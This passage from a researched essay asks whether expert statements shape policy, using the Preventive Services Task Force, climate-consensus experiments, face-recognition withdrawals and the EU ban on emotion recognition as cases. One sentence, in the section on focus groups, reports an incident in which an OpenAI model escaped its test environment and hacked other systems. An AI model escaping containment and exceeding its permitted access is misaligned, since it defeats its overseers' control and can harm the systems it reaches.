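The main objection to this view is that institutions adopt the statements that suit them. A government that wants to regulate can cite the experts who agree, and one that doesn't can say the science is unsettled, as tobacco companies did for decades. If so, a rule that cites a statement might have passed without it.

The Task Force's design partly solves this problem, because insurers cannot choose which of its A and B grades to follow. But because the grades bind insurers, politicians and companies have a strong reason to want control of the panel. In June 2025, the Supreme Court confirmed that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has authority over it. The health department called off the panel's July meeting, and Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health* (2026) reports that later meetings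 also did not take place before Kennedy appointed half of the panel in September 2026.

AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) describes the November meeting, the first since March 2025 to take up recommendations. Some members said health department officials had edited a cervical cancer recommendation, including by removing references to race and ethnicity. Staff told them the changes were editorial, and members disagreed. AcademyHealth, a professional society for health researchers, also judged that members asked rigorous questions, so the new panel has not simply done what officials wanted.

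Whoever controls a panel can also keep it idle. In May 2026 the Cancer Society added new stool tests and a blood test to its colorectal guideline. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *The Best Screening Colon Cancer Screening Test* that private insurers did not have to pay for several of them unless the Task Force acted, and half its seats were empty at the time.

States can reduce this dependence on a single panel. Kentucky has required insurers since January 2025 to cover any cancer screening consistent with nationally recognised guidelines, including those of the American College of Gastroenterology (ACG), according to the doctors' society's own account, *State legislative victories on CRC screening and prior authorization*. A federal official cannot suspend that rule by leaving one panel without members. But the rule also gives specialist societies, whose members may earn money from the tests,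 more say over what insurers must cover.

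## The view that statements change public expectations, and its critics

A statement that no deployer follows and no regulator adopts may still change what people consider acceptable. Once well-known scientists sign a warning, a journalist, civil servant or junior engineer can raise the same worry without looking like a crank. Once enough people share the worry, a company that goes ahead has to explain itself to customers and recruits, which is embarrassing even if nobody can punish the company. People who hold this view expect the process to take years.

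Research on agenda-setting supports the early part of this account. Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage has more influence on which problems people think about than on their opinions about those problems. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking almost exactly matched the ranking of issues by amount of coverage. Editors might have been following their readers, so Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later showed volunteers edited television news for several days. People whose bulletins contained extra stories about weak national defences came to rate defence as a more important problem. An open letter lets experts seek such coverage with little effort, though it competes with everything else in the news that week.

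### How a norm spreads

Attention fades unless it turns into a norm, a shared expectation about how a certain kind of person, company or state should behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) described how norms spread among states in three stages. During "emergence", campaigners try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. If a critical mass of states agrees, a "cascade" begins, in which other governments adopt the norm with little pressure at home because they want to look legitimate, fit in with their peers and think well of themselves. In the last stage, "internalization", people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

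Women's suffrage took a long time to reach a tipping point. The American campaign dates from 1848, but only by 1930 had 20 countries, about a third of the total, given women the vote. All of them did so under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Over the next twenty years about 48 more followed, including countries with no such pressure. Support for a ban on landmines grew much faster, from 60 countries in May 1997 to 124 that December.

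Many norms never gain enough support to spread widely. The temperance campaign against alcohol failed, although many of the people who ran it also ran campaigns that succeeded. Norms seem to do better when they are clear and specific, resemble something people already accept, and protect vulnerable people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. A warning about chatbots that encourage teenagers to hurt themselves fits that description much better than a warning about the gradual loss of human control.

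Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest detecting a norm before behaviour changes by looking for excuses. The United States kept using landmines in South Korea but felt it had to explain why, which it would not have done if nobody objected to mines. By this test, there is little sign that the 2017 letter on extreme vetting changed expectations. ICE's excuse in 2018 was purely technical, and the official who defended AI screening in 2025 appealed to a rival norm, that governments should use all the information they can get.

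The theory describes successes better than it predicts them. The two scholars admitted that nobody could say in advance when a norm would reach its tipping point. Their evidence comes from governments, which care about their standing with one another, and a start-up with a few police forces as customers may not care what other companies think. Defenders can also always say that a statement with no effect so far needs more time. That would have been correct for most of the suffrage campaign, but it makes the view hard to refute.

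### What people do when they hear that experts agree

Experiments on climate change provide the best test of whether expert agreement changes opinion. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) divided 10,527 people into three groups. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group was also told that 88 per cent agree it is a crisis, and the third read a control message. Beforehand, participants guessed on average that 85 per cent of scientists agreed that humans are the cause.

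The 97 per cent message corrected the guesses by 0.47 standard deviations, which means that the average reader then gave a higher figure than about 68 per cent of the control group. The effect shrank with each step from what scientists think towards what governments should do:

| Outcome | Effect of the 97 per cent message, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
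| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from zero, and adding the crisis figure did not help. Most participants were urban graduates, who may have had less room to change their minds. But two earlier meta-analyses also found a sizeable effect on what people think scientists believe and effects of only about 0.1 on what people believe themselves. One of them found that climate messages did not change support for public action. Right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their guesses at least as much as others, so the message did not backfire.

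There is less research on AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement raised support for AI. The experiments concern beneficial uses of AI, so they show that expert agreement can change opinion about AI, but not that a warning would do the same.

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* reports an experiment in which 482 of 993 parents received information suggesting that unrestricted use of AI tools erodes quantitative skills. Their beliefs shifted by 0.43 standard deviations, and on average they went from thinking AI helps with these skills to thinking it harms them. They were no less keen to get AI tools for their own children, but they became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone. This makes sense if parents fear that a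 child without the tools will fall behind classmates who have them. Competing companies face a similar problem. If the result holds more widely, warnings may do little to change what people buy while making it easier for a legislature or school board to act.

It is unclear why the parents' policy views changed when the climate readers' did not. Possible reasons are that the parents were learning about a harm to children and that climate policy is a much older and more partisan argument. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, a US study, found that views of AI science are less politicised than views of climate science, which would leave more people open to persuasion.

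The evidence that warnings of human extinction change public expectations is thin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk and discussion on whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. Their median estimate of the probability rose from 50 to 70 per cent. However, an audience that starts at 50 per cent is not typical of the public, there was no comparison group, and one co-author, Nate Soares, prominently argues that the risk is very high. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme and that jobs and children were the strongest. They also work in advocacy, but their result is less favourable to people who warn about extinction.

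### Warnings from people who sell the product

Some critics think certain warnings do harm. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that talk of the end of humanity draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, and suits the companies that build it. A chief executive who says a future model might kill everyone is also saying that the company's technology is extremely powerful. The executive also suggests that governments will need the company's own experts to regulate the technology, and moves the conversation from what the company did last year to what a machine might do in ten years.

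In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants rated as more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, ratings of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such fall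 in the third and largest experiment.

That is good evidence about readers, but the objection is at least as much about legislators, funders and editors. A committee with time for one hearing has to choose between two concerns that a survey respondent can hold at once. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on how committees spend their time, so the distraction objection remains unresolved for these decision-makers, where it matters most.

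The charge that warnings are advertising is harder to test because a company can sincerely believe a warning and also profit from it. The charge is more plausible when an executive only asks the world to take the risk seriously, which gives up nothing, than when the executive asks for a law that would delay the company's own next product. It also explains little about signatories with nothing to sell, such as the academics who joined company heads in signing the 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fear doesn't seem to have improved the industry's image either, though the warnings may still appeal to investors. In the US study of attitudes to AI science, people viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general, and their strongest concern was unintended consequences.

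### What a public stand costs the experts

Experts who take sides may lose the trust that made their opinions valuable. The best-known evidence is Zhang's *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). In the summer of 2021, he randomly assigned half of 4,260 Americans to read a summary of the scientific journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president, and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design.

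The endorsement lowered Trump supporters' belief that *Nature* gives well-informed advice by 0.85 standard deviations, nearly twice as much as the climate message raised estimates of scientific agreement. When the survey offered articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 23 per cent of Trump supporters who had seen the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37 per cent in the control group. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did not change either side's view of which candidate would handle the pandemic better.

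Trump supporters' trust in US scientists generally also fell, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, confirmed the damage to *Nature* but found weaker evidence for the wider loss of trust. Zhang noted that he could not tell how long the effects lasted.

Telling people whom to vote for is an extreme case. Most expert statements on AI concern a policy or a product, and these seem to damage credibility much less. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes an experiment in which more than 1,200 people read statements by a scientist at six levels of advocacy. According to PsyPost, the scientist lost credibility only when calling for more nuclear power plants, not when calling for limits on emissions from coal plants. A request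 specific enough to enforce may therefore also be controversial enough to reduce trust in the experts who make it.

Protest seems to damage a scientist's credibility slightly more than advocacy does. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, found that people judged a climate scientist who attended rallies slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures, but no less persuasive. When the scientist used civil disobedience, trust in the scientist's whole field also fell. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, found that a scientist who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling lost no credibility compared with one who only endorsed the protest, but the scientist's involvement did not reduce support for drilling. In these studies, both the harm and the benefit of speaking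 out are small.

The harm from expert statements may lie in the loss of independent advice rather than in their effect on public opinion. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke argues that a petition over the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, made science's leading institutions look as if they had already taken a side. As a result, he argues, the country lost an independent assessment that politicians might have trusted. The loss was not total, since the American Physical Society published an influential study of the plan's laser and particle-beam weapons in 1987. But any body that wants both to campaign and to advise faces this risk, which bears on Bommasani's proposal that an AI conference should settle technical questions for regulators.

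Staying silent also has a downside for experts. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, found that in most countries most people trust scientists and want them to be more involved in policymaking.

### Whether events do the work

Another objection is that events change people's minds, and experts write letters afterward. The timing on AI fits this account. In 2015, thousands of people signed an open letter about making AI beneficial, but it made no lasting impression on the public. Hoes and Gilardi observe that the argument about catastrophic risk became prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The well-known letters followed in 2023. Politicians also respond to events, as senators did when they asked for more social media screening after the San Bernardino attack.

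Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports focus groups in which one argument for AI safety rules worked with conservative and liberal men and women. The argument began with familiar problems such as jobs and privacy, moved to a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then raised future catastrophes. Focus groups are weak evidence, and these participants were reacting to an incident that someone had selected and explained to them.

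Defenders of statements build their reply on that last point, arguing that events need interpreting and that people who already have an interpretation have an advantage. The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials in Washington in the 1970s, concluded that a crisis opens a short window in which governments reach for proposals that specialists have already prepared. The origin of the Red Cross fits this view. Armies had left wounded men to die for centuries without any battle leading to a treaty. The battle of Solferino in 1859 led to the first Geneva Convention because Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw its aftermath, campaigned for one.

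Experts sometimes influence policy without a dramatic event. In 1986 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended a ban on smoking on domestic flights, and the next year Congress banned it on short ones. Flight attendants had campaigned for this for years, so the committee was not solely responsible, but no disaster had prompted the ban. Letters probably matter most after an event has made people look for an explanation, but their separate effect is also hardest to measure then.

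### Three questions that divide the views

Sceptics usually think the outcome would have been the same without the experts' statement, because a deployer that gives way was often already losing money or facing a scandal. Those who stress institutions can point to a rule that repeats the experts' wording, or to an official who cites it. It is harder to show that a statement worked by changing public expectations, since public opinion has many causes and rarely leaves written evidence. That requires evidence that the deployer was worried about what people would think, and that the experts had given people their reason for thinking it.

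Sceptics think a statement with no institution behind it can work only where complying is easy or the deployer's reputation is at risk. The institutional view implies that statements will rarely work without institutional backing. Finnemore and Sikkink think most norms need to become part of formal rules or organisations before they spread widely, but women's suffrage began to do so without this. Settling the question would require cases in which a deployer gave up something valuable before any regulator, court, insurer or buyer had acted.

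How long a statement's effect lasts depends on whether it led to a concession, a rule or a norm. A deployer can withdraw a concession when it stops being convenient, as the return of automated visa screening suggests. A rule lasts longer, but a new government can repeal it or, as with the Preventive Services Task Force, leave the body behind it short of members. A norm that people have internalised should outlast both. Evidence of such a norm would be a deployer that could profit from a practice, faces no rule against it, and still does not try it.

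## Face recognition and emotion recognition

Face recognition software identifies people from pictures of their faces. Emotion recognition software tries to work out what a person is feeling. Researchers published damaging evidence about both in 2018 and 2019, and by the summer of 2022 large companies had stopped selling some products of each kind. Since then, the European Union has banned employers and schools from using AI to read emotions, while American immigration agents can now identify people in the street by pointing a phone at them.

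### How a police search works

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers called a template, compares it with the templates in a database, and returns the closest matches in order of similarity. The database may hold mugshots, driving-licence photos or pictures copied from the web. An examiner then decides whether to pass any of the matches to a detective.

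Searching a large database makes false matches almost certain. Suppose the software mistakes one person for another once in every million comparisons. A search of 10 million photos will then turn up about ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database. If the software makes this mistake more often with Black faces, more innocent Black people will appear in the results, and the police will wrongly arrest more of them.

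The best-known early studies measured facial analysis, which is slightly different from face recognition. Facial analysis is engineers' term for guessing a person's gender and age, and much of the commercial software of the time had this function too.

### Error rates and the letter to Amazon

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women (Popular Science, *Why Microsoft is rolling back its AI-powered facial analysis tech*), while error rates for lighter-skinned men ranged from 0 to 0.8 per cent.

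Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test and published the results in January 2019. All three companies had released new versions, which cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. The researchers also tested two companies that the first study had left out. Amazon's Rekognition misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos misclassified 22.5 per cent.

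This is unusually good evidence that public criticism changed a product, because it includes companies that were not in the first audit. However, nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, and they may also have been improving. The pattern recurred in later work. According to *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon had by then released a new version in response to an audit of its software. Clarifai, the one company in that study whose gender classification nobody had publicly audited, had notably larger gaps between groups. The companies also had a commercial reason to make these fixes, because software that works on more faces is easier to sell.

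In the spring of 2019, a group of AI researchers published an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement. Metz and Singer (2019), in *A.I. experts question Amazon's facial recognition technology*, counted at least 25 signatories, including staff of Google, Facebook and Microsoft, while Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition* put the number at about 45. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon. They argued that no law or required standard ensured that the police would use the software without infringing civil liberties. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* noted that Amazon had reportedly also offered Rekognition to the Department of Homeland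 Security to identify immigrants.

Amazon replied that police use face matching, which is a different function from guessing a person's gender. This was a fair objection to treating the study as evidence about policing. Evidence on matching came eight months later, in December 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported tests of 189 matching algorithms. When checking whether two photos showed the same person, many of the algorithms produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Amazon had not submitted its software, so the tests did not show how well Rekognition performed.

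The company kept selling to the police for more than a year after the letter. In May 2019, activist investors proposed ending sales to governments, but shareholders voted the proposal down by a huge margin.

### June 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2020 | A Minneapolis police officer kills George Floyd, and protests spread across the country |
| 26 May | The ACM, the computing society, mentions that its statement on face recognition is almost ready |
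| 8 June | IBM tells Congress that it has stopped offering general-purpose face recognition |
| 10 June | Amazon suspends police use of Rekognition for a year |
| 11 June | Microsoft promises not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a national law exists |
| 24 June | The New York Times reports the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the US caused by a false face match |
| 30 June | The ACM's US policy committee calls for suspension of the technology |

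The ACM committee asked for "an immediate suspension" of private and governmental use of face recognition wherever it was likely to harm established human and legal rights. The statement came three weeks after the withdrawals, so it cannot have caused them. It wasn't a reaction to the protests either. In *Apologizing for the Poorly-Written Tweet*, Cherri Pancake (2020), the society's president, apologised for a social media post that some readers had taken as an endorsement of the industry, and revealed that the ACM's policy groups had been drafting the statement before the protests. Formal procedure delayed its release until after the protests had changed others' minds.

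The statement's wording also limited its effect, because a police department that believes its searches respect people's rights can conclude that the call does not apply to it. Biometric Update's *ACM's U.S. Policy Committee pushes for facial recognition suspension* reported that Boston's mayor signed a city ban at about the same time, but the city council had voted for it before the ACM's announcement. The ACLU's *Facial Recognition Moratorium and Divestment Letter* did cite the statement, alongside the NIST study, in asking Congress to act.

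The 2019 letter is more likely to have had influence than the ACM's statement, but the timing is evidence against it. Amazon resisted the letter for 14 months, then changed its policy 16 days after Floyd's death. IBM, which the letter had not addressed, acted two days before Amazon and went further. Three competitors changed policy in the same week, probably in response to the same event. Amazon was also under pressure before the letter. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts* called the researchers "a new and uniquely authoritative voice" alongside the consumers, shareholders and civil rights groups that had already spoken out.

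However, Floyd's killing had nothing to do with face recognition. The companies could have shown concern about racist policing by giving money or issuing a statement, and face recognition would not have come to mind unless someone had already tied it to racial bias. Buolamwini and her colleagues had made that connection, together with the ACLU, which had campaigned against Rekognition since 2018. New America, a Washington think tank, noted in *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) that all three companies cited the effects on people of colour. Amazon said that its pause would give Congress time to legislate, much as the 2019 signatories had wanted. This fits Kingdon's point about crises and ready-made proposals.

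### What the withdrawals left in place

The three companies gave up little. Microsoft said it was not selling face recognition to US police at the time, and IBM was a small player in the market. The best-known police users of Rekognition were a sheriff's office in Oregon and the Orlando police in Florida, and Orlando had only tried it out. By the cost argument, a deployer is likely to yield in a case like this, because complying cost almost nothing and the reputational risk that month was very high.

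The promises were also narrow. Amazon exempted groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children. Microsoft's promise covered police departments but did not mention federal agencies. IBM had withdrawn only "general purpose" software, and in 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometric platform for the British Home Office, including face matching for the police. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 position because the system was not for mass surveillance. Amazon, however, later extended its one-year suspension indefinitely when the year ended without a federal law.

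Specialist suppliers already served most of the police market, so the withdrawals left almost no gap to fill. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches because of the false match that the Times reported that June. The search ran on a system from DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina contractor, using algorithms from the Japanese company NEC and from Rank One Computing in Colorado. None of these companies joined the withdrawals, and neither did Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photos from websites and social media so that police could search for people who had never had a mugshot taken. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that the company had run nearly a million searches for US police.

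Police also continued to misuse the results. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people identified by the software without gathering independent evidence. In May it reported that the New Orleans police had received automatic alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras that scanned passing faces, although a city ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects.

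Immigration enforcement has changed the most. In June 2025, 404 Media revealed that ICE had given its agents a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. In January 2026, DHS named NEC as the supplier. A lawsuit filed that month by Illinois and Chicago alleges that agents have used the app more than 100,000 times. Representative Bennie Thompson, who cited the experts against extreme vetting in 2018, said ICE had told his committee that officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. ICE also signed a contract with Clearview in September 2025 worth up to several million dollars.

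These uses go well beyond what worried the researchers in 2019. An agent holding someone on a pavement has far less time to doubt a result than an examiner reviewing a list of candidates at a desk. DHS allegedly rescinded, without announcement, the directive that might have restrained it.

Amazon and Microsoft yielded to the researchers, but the police use of face recognition that the researchers objected to grew. Both companies reached step three on the scale of uptake, because they can lift their suspensions at any time, which makes the change temporary, however long it has lasted. For their effect on police use across the United States, the letter and the ACM's statement rate no higher than step two. Where police did accept binding limits, a court case was usually a bigger factor. Detroit, for example, settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match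 alone.

### How often faces match feelings

Emotion recognition software assumes, as most people do, that an angry person scowls and a happy one smiles. In 2019 the Association for Psychological Science, a society of research psychologists, published a review of the evidence for this assumption in a journal of commissioned reports on questions of public interest. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) covered more than 1,000 published findings and concentrated on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The five researchers came from psychology, neuroscience and computer science.

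Barrett and colleagues set four conditions that a facial expression must meet before it can be used to infer an emotion. For a scowl to indicate anger, people should scowl most times they are angry (reliability) and seldom when they are not (specificity). Both patterns should hold across studies, cultures and situations (generalisability), and researchers need good grounds for believing that the people they studied really were angry (validity).

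The best figures on reliability come from a meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, which combined 76 studies of 4,487 people. The expected expression appeared in 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, and in between 11 and 35 per cent for particular emotions. Field studies gave similar results. In two of them, psychologists filmed judo fighters who had just won a match. In one, 8 of 55 winners showed the smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, supposedly the sign of real joy, and all 8 did so while interacting with other people. In the other, 25 of 119 winners showed it.

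Most studies did not report how often the expected face appears without the emotion, so nobody can calculate specificity properly. To see why this matters, suppose a job candidate feels angry in 100 of 1,000 moments in an interview and scowls in 25 of those 100, which is about the rate Barrett gives for anger. Suppose the candidate also scowls in 90 of the other 900 moments, while concentrating or because of a stomach ache. Software that detects every scowl correctly will count 115, of which only 25 reflect anger. If it reports each scowl as anger, 78 per cent of its reports will be wrong, and it will still miss three quarters of the angry moments.

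Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure, in the body or the brain, that reliably identifies an emotion. Researchers therefore compare facial movements with what people say they feel or what observers think they feel. A program trained on photos that observers have labelled "angry" can score very well by agreeing with the observers. The developer may not notice that the score shows how well the program has learned a shared stereotype of anger. People come much closer to the stereotype when they pose an expression on request than when they feel the emotion.

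The review did find some link between facial expressions and feelings. For most of the six emotions, the expected expression appeared more often than chance would predict, with an average correlation of 0.31 between the expression and a measure of the feeling. Some psychologists think the field should drop the six categories and study richer signals. In the same issue of the journal, Alan Cowen and three colleagues argued that people express more than 20 emotions through a mixture of face, voice and body, in ways that depend on the situation. Cowen later founded Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring expression.

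Later research has supported both sides. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that even actors portraying an emotion did not keep to the standard facial expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 experiment in North America, Europe and Japan, found that facial expressions predict at least 12 dimensions of what people feel. But its predictions concern the aggregate experience of many people, which leaves much room for error in the judgements employers were buying, each about one candidate in one interview.

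Barrett and her colleagues recommended more research and did not ask anyone to withdraw a product. But they also wrote that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl, as much of the technology tries to do. In December 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, used this finding to call on regulators to ban emotion recognition in decisions that affect people's lives and opportunities.

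### HireVue

HireVue sells software that records job interviews on video, and for some employers it also scored candidates, partly on their facial movements. In October 2019 the Washington Post published an article in which Barrett said she was strongly sceptical of the system. Weeks later the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's claims to measure traits such as "emotional intelligence" were unproven and its practices unfair. The complaint relied partly on soft law. EPIC's *Consumer Cases* lists failure to meet the OECD AI Principles, which are not binding on companies, among HireVue's alleged failings.

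HireVue removed face analysis from its new assessments early in 2020 (in March, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*) and announced the change in January 2021. The company gave a commercial and technical reason. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, wrote in *Industry leadership* (2021) that software had become so much better at analysing what candidates said that their faces added little. She told Fortune that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*).

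HireVue did not cite the Barrett review, but its own finding is close to what one would expect from it. If faces are a poor guide to feelings, scores for facial movement should predict little about job performance. The company could have discovered this on its own, and it had an incentive to look. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Kahn that, given people's concerns about bias, "it wasn't worth the incremental value". He was weighing those concerns against a benefit that had turned out to be tiny.

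Other pressures arrived at the same time. From January 2020, an Illinois law required employers to tell candidates when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. HireVue publicly supported the law. EPIC (2021) linked HireVue's decision to its own complaint, although the Commission never announced any action. The case reaches step four on the scale for face analysis only, since HireVue continued to score what candidates said. Criticism probably hastened the decision, and the scientific review was at most a remote cause.

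### Microsoft

The connection is easier to document at Microsoft. On the second page of their review, Barrett and colleagues quoted the company's website as claiming that certain emotions are "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would no longer infer emotions. It also stopped inferring gender, age, smiles, hair and make-up. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested Microsoft's software on gender.

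Microsoft (2022) wrote that experts inside and outside the company had highlighted "the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of 'emotions'", and it mentioned the difficulty of generalising across regions and demographic groups. The second point matches the review's criticism on generalisability, but Microsoft did not name the review or any other study. It also gave privacy as a reason.

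Microsoft had motives beyond the science. *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (Hill, 2022) describes years of complaints from activists and academics that such tools were biased, unreliable or invasive. Lawmakers in Europe were already debating the AI Act. But no scandal forced the company to act that month, and Reuters (2022) reported that it had been examining whether emotion recognition was rooted in science since at least the previous year. If the scientific argument had mattered, we would expect a long internal review followed by a decision justified on the same grounds. But we have only the company's public explanation, and there may have been little demand for the product.

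Microsoft stopped offering emotion recognition in Azure Face to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* kept an exception for tools that help people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes surroundings to blind people. Academics at the Emotional AI Lab pointed out that the retirement applied only to Azure Face, and that Microsoft had promised only careful analysis of its other systems that infer emotions.

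Amazon and Google kept offering emotion labels in their image services. The review applied equally to their products, so the science cannot explain the difference between the companies. Microsoft had a formal internal process that required staff to show that a system was fit for its purpose, which allowed the science to influence the decision. Marchant and other defenders of soft law would recognise this mechanism, though here the institution that adopted the experts' view was the deployer itself. The withdrawal has lasted, which puts this product at step four.

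### The European ban

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 did not ban emotion recognition. It mostly required deployers to tell people when they were using it, with stricter rules for the police and border guards. Two months later the EU's data protection authorities jointly asked for a general ban, with exceptions for uses such as health. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban in workplaces, schools, policing and border control. After negotiations with national governments, the final Act banned it only in workplaces and education.

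Article 5(1)(f) contains the ban, and Recital 44 explains the legislators' reasons for it. A recital does not create obligations, but judges use it to interpret the articles. Recital 44 begins with "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and then lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". A 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues had used the same three terms, in the same order, as headings for shortcomings in the research. The Parliament's 2023 draft was closer still, because it explained each term in brackets with phrases that resemble the review's.

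This is the clearest trace of an expert document in either history. The legislators did not name the review and may have taken the wording from a campaign group or an adviser who had read it, but the list almost certainly originated in the review.

The science does not explain why the ban covers workplaces and education but not border control. If faces are a poor guide to feelings in an office, they are just as poor at a border crossing, where the Act still allows emotion recognition under its rules for high-risk systems. The recital's other argument, about the imbalance of power at work and in education, applies at least as well to border control. Governments were negotiating over tools that their own police might want. The scientific finding seems to have helped the ban pass for private employers, whom governments were more willing to restrain.

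The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. It includes recruitment. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) gives the example of a video interview tool that judges a candidate's enthusiasm or stress from face and voice, much like the product HireVue had already changed. The main limits are these:

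- Employers and schools may use systems intended strictly for medical or safety reasons. The science gives no special reason to trust the software in medicine, so this exception also reflects a judgement about benefits.
- The ban covers emotions and apparently leaves out intentions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. A tool that claims to predict whether a worker means to quit might therefore escape it.
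- The Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the rhythm of someone's typing. Software that reads only the words of an email falls outside.
- Detecting physical states such as tiredness does not count as inferring an emotion.
- A call centre may still analyse its customers' emotions, though not its employees'.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator is known to have fined anyone under the ban. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Italy's data protection authority formally warned Myndoor, a small company near Milan whose plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams estimated workers' stress from their messages. Employees chose whether to turn the plug-in on, and their employer could see a weekly report only if at least ten of them were using it. Only one company had received such a report, and it could not have identified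 anyone from it. The authority therefore found too little evidence of a past violation, but warned that giving employers these reports in future would probably break the law.

The authority cited Article 5(1)(f), but based most of its reasoning on data protection law and on Italian rules that forbid employers to collect information irrelevant to the job. The plug-in analysed written text, which the Commission's guidelines place outside the ban, so it would be a stretch to say the decision enforced the Barrett review's findings about faces. The decision shows that regulators can combine the ban with older laws that inspectors already enforce.

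Denmark's digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, a trade article from about 14 months after the ban began, complained that vendors were still selling emotion recognition for workplaces and expected the first major case later in the year. An employer that wanted to ignore the ban could reasonably have thought a penalty unlikely in the ban's first two years. A large company with a compliance department would probably obey anyway, so the ban may matter most for customers who would never have read the science.

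### Why emotion recognition met more lasting limits

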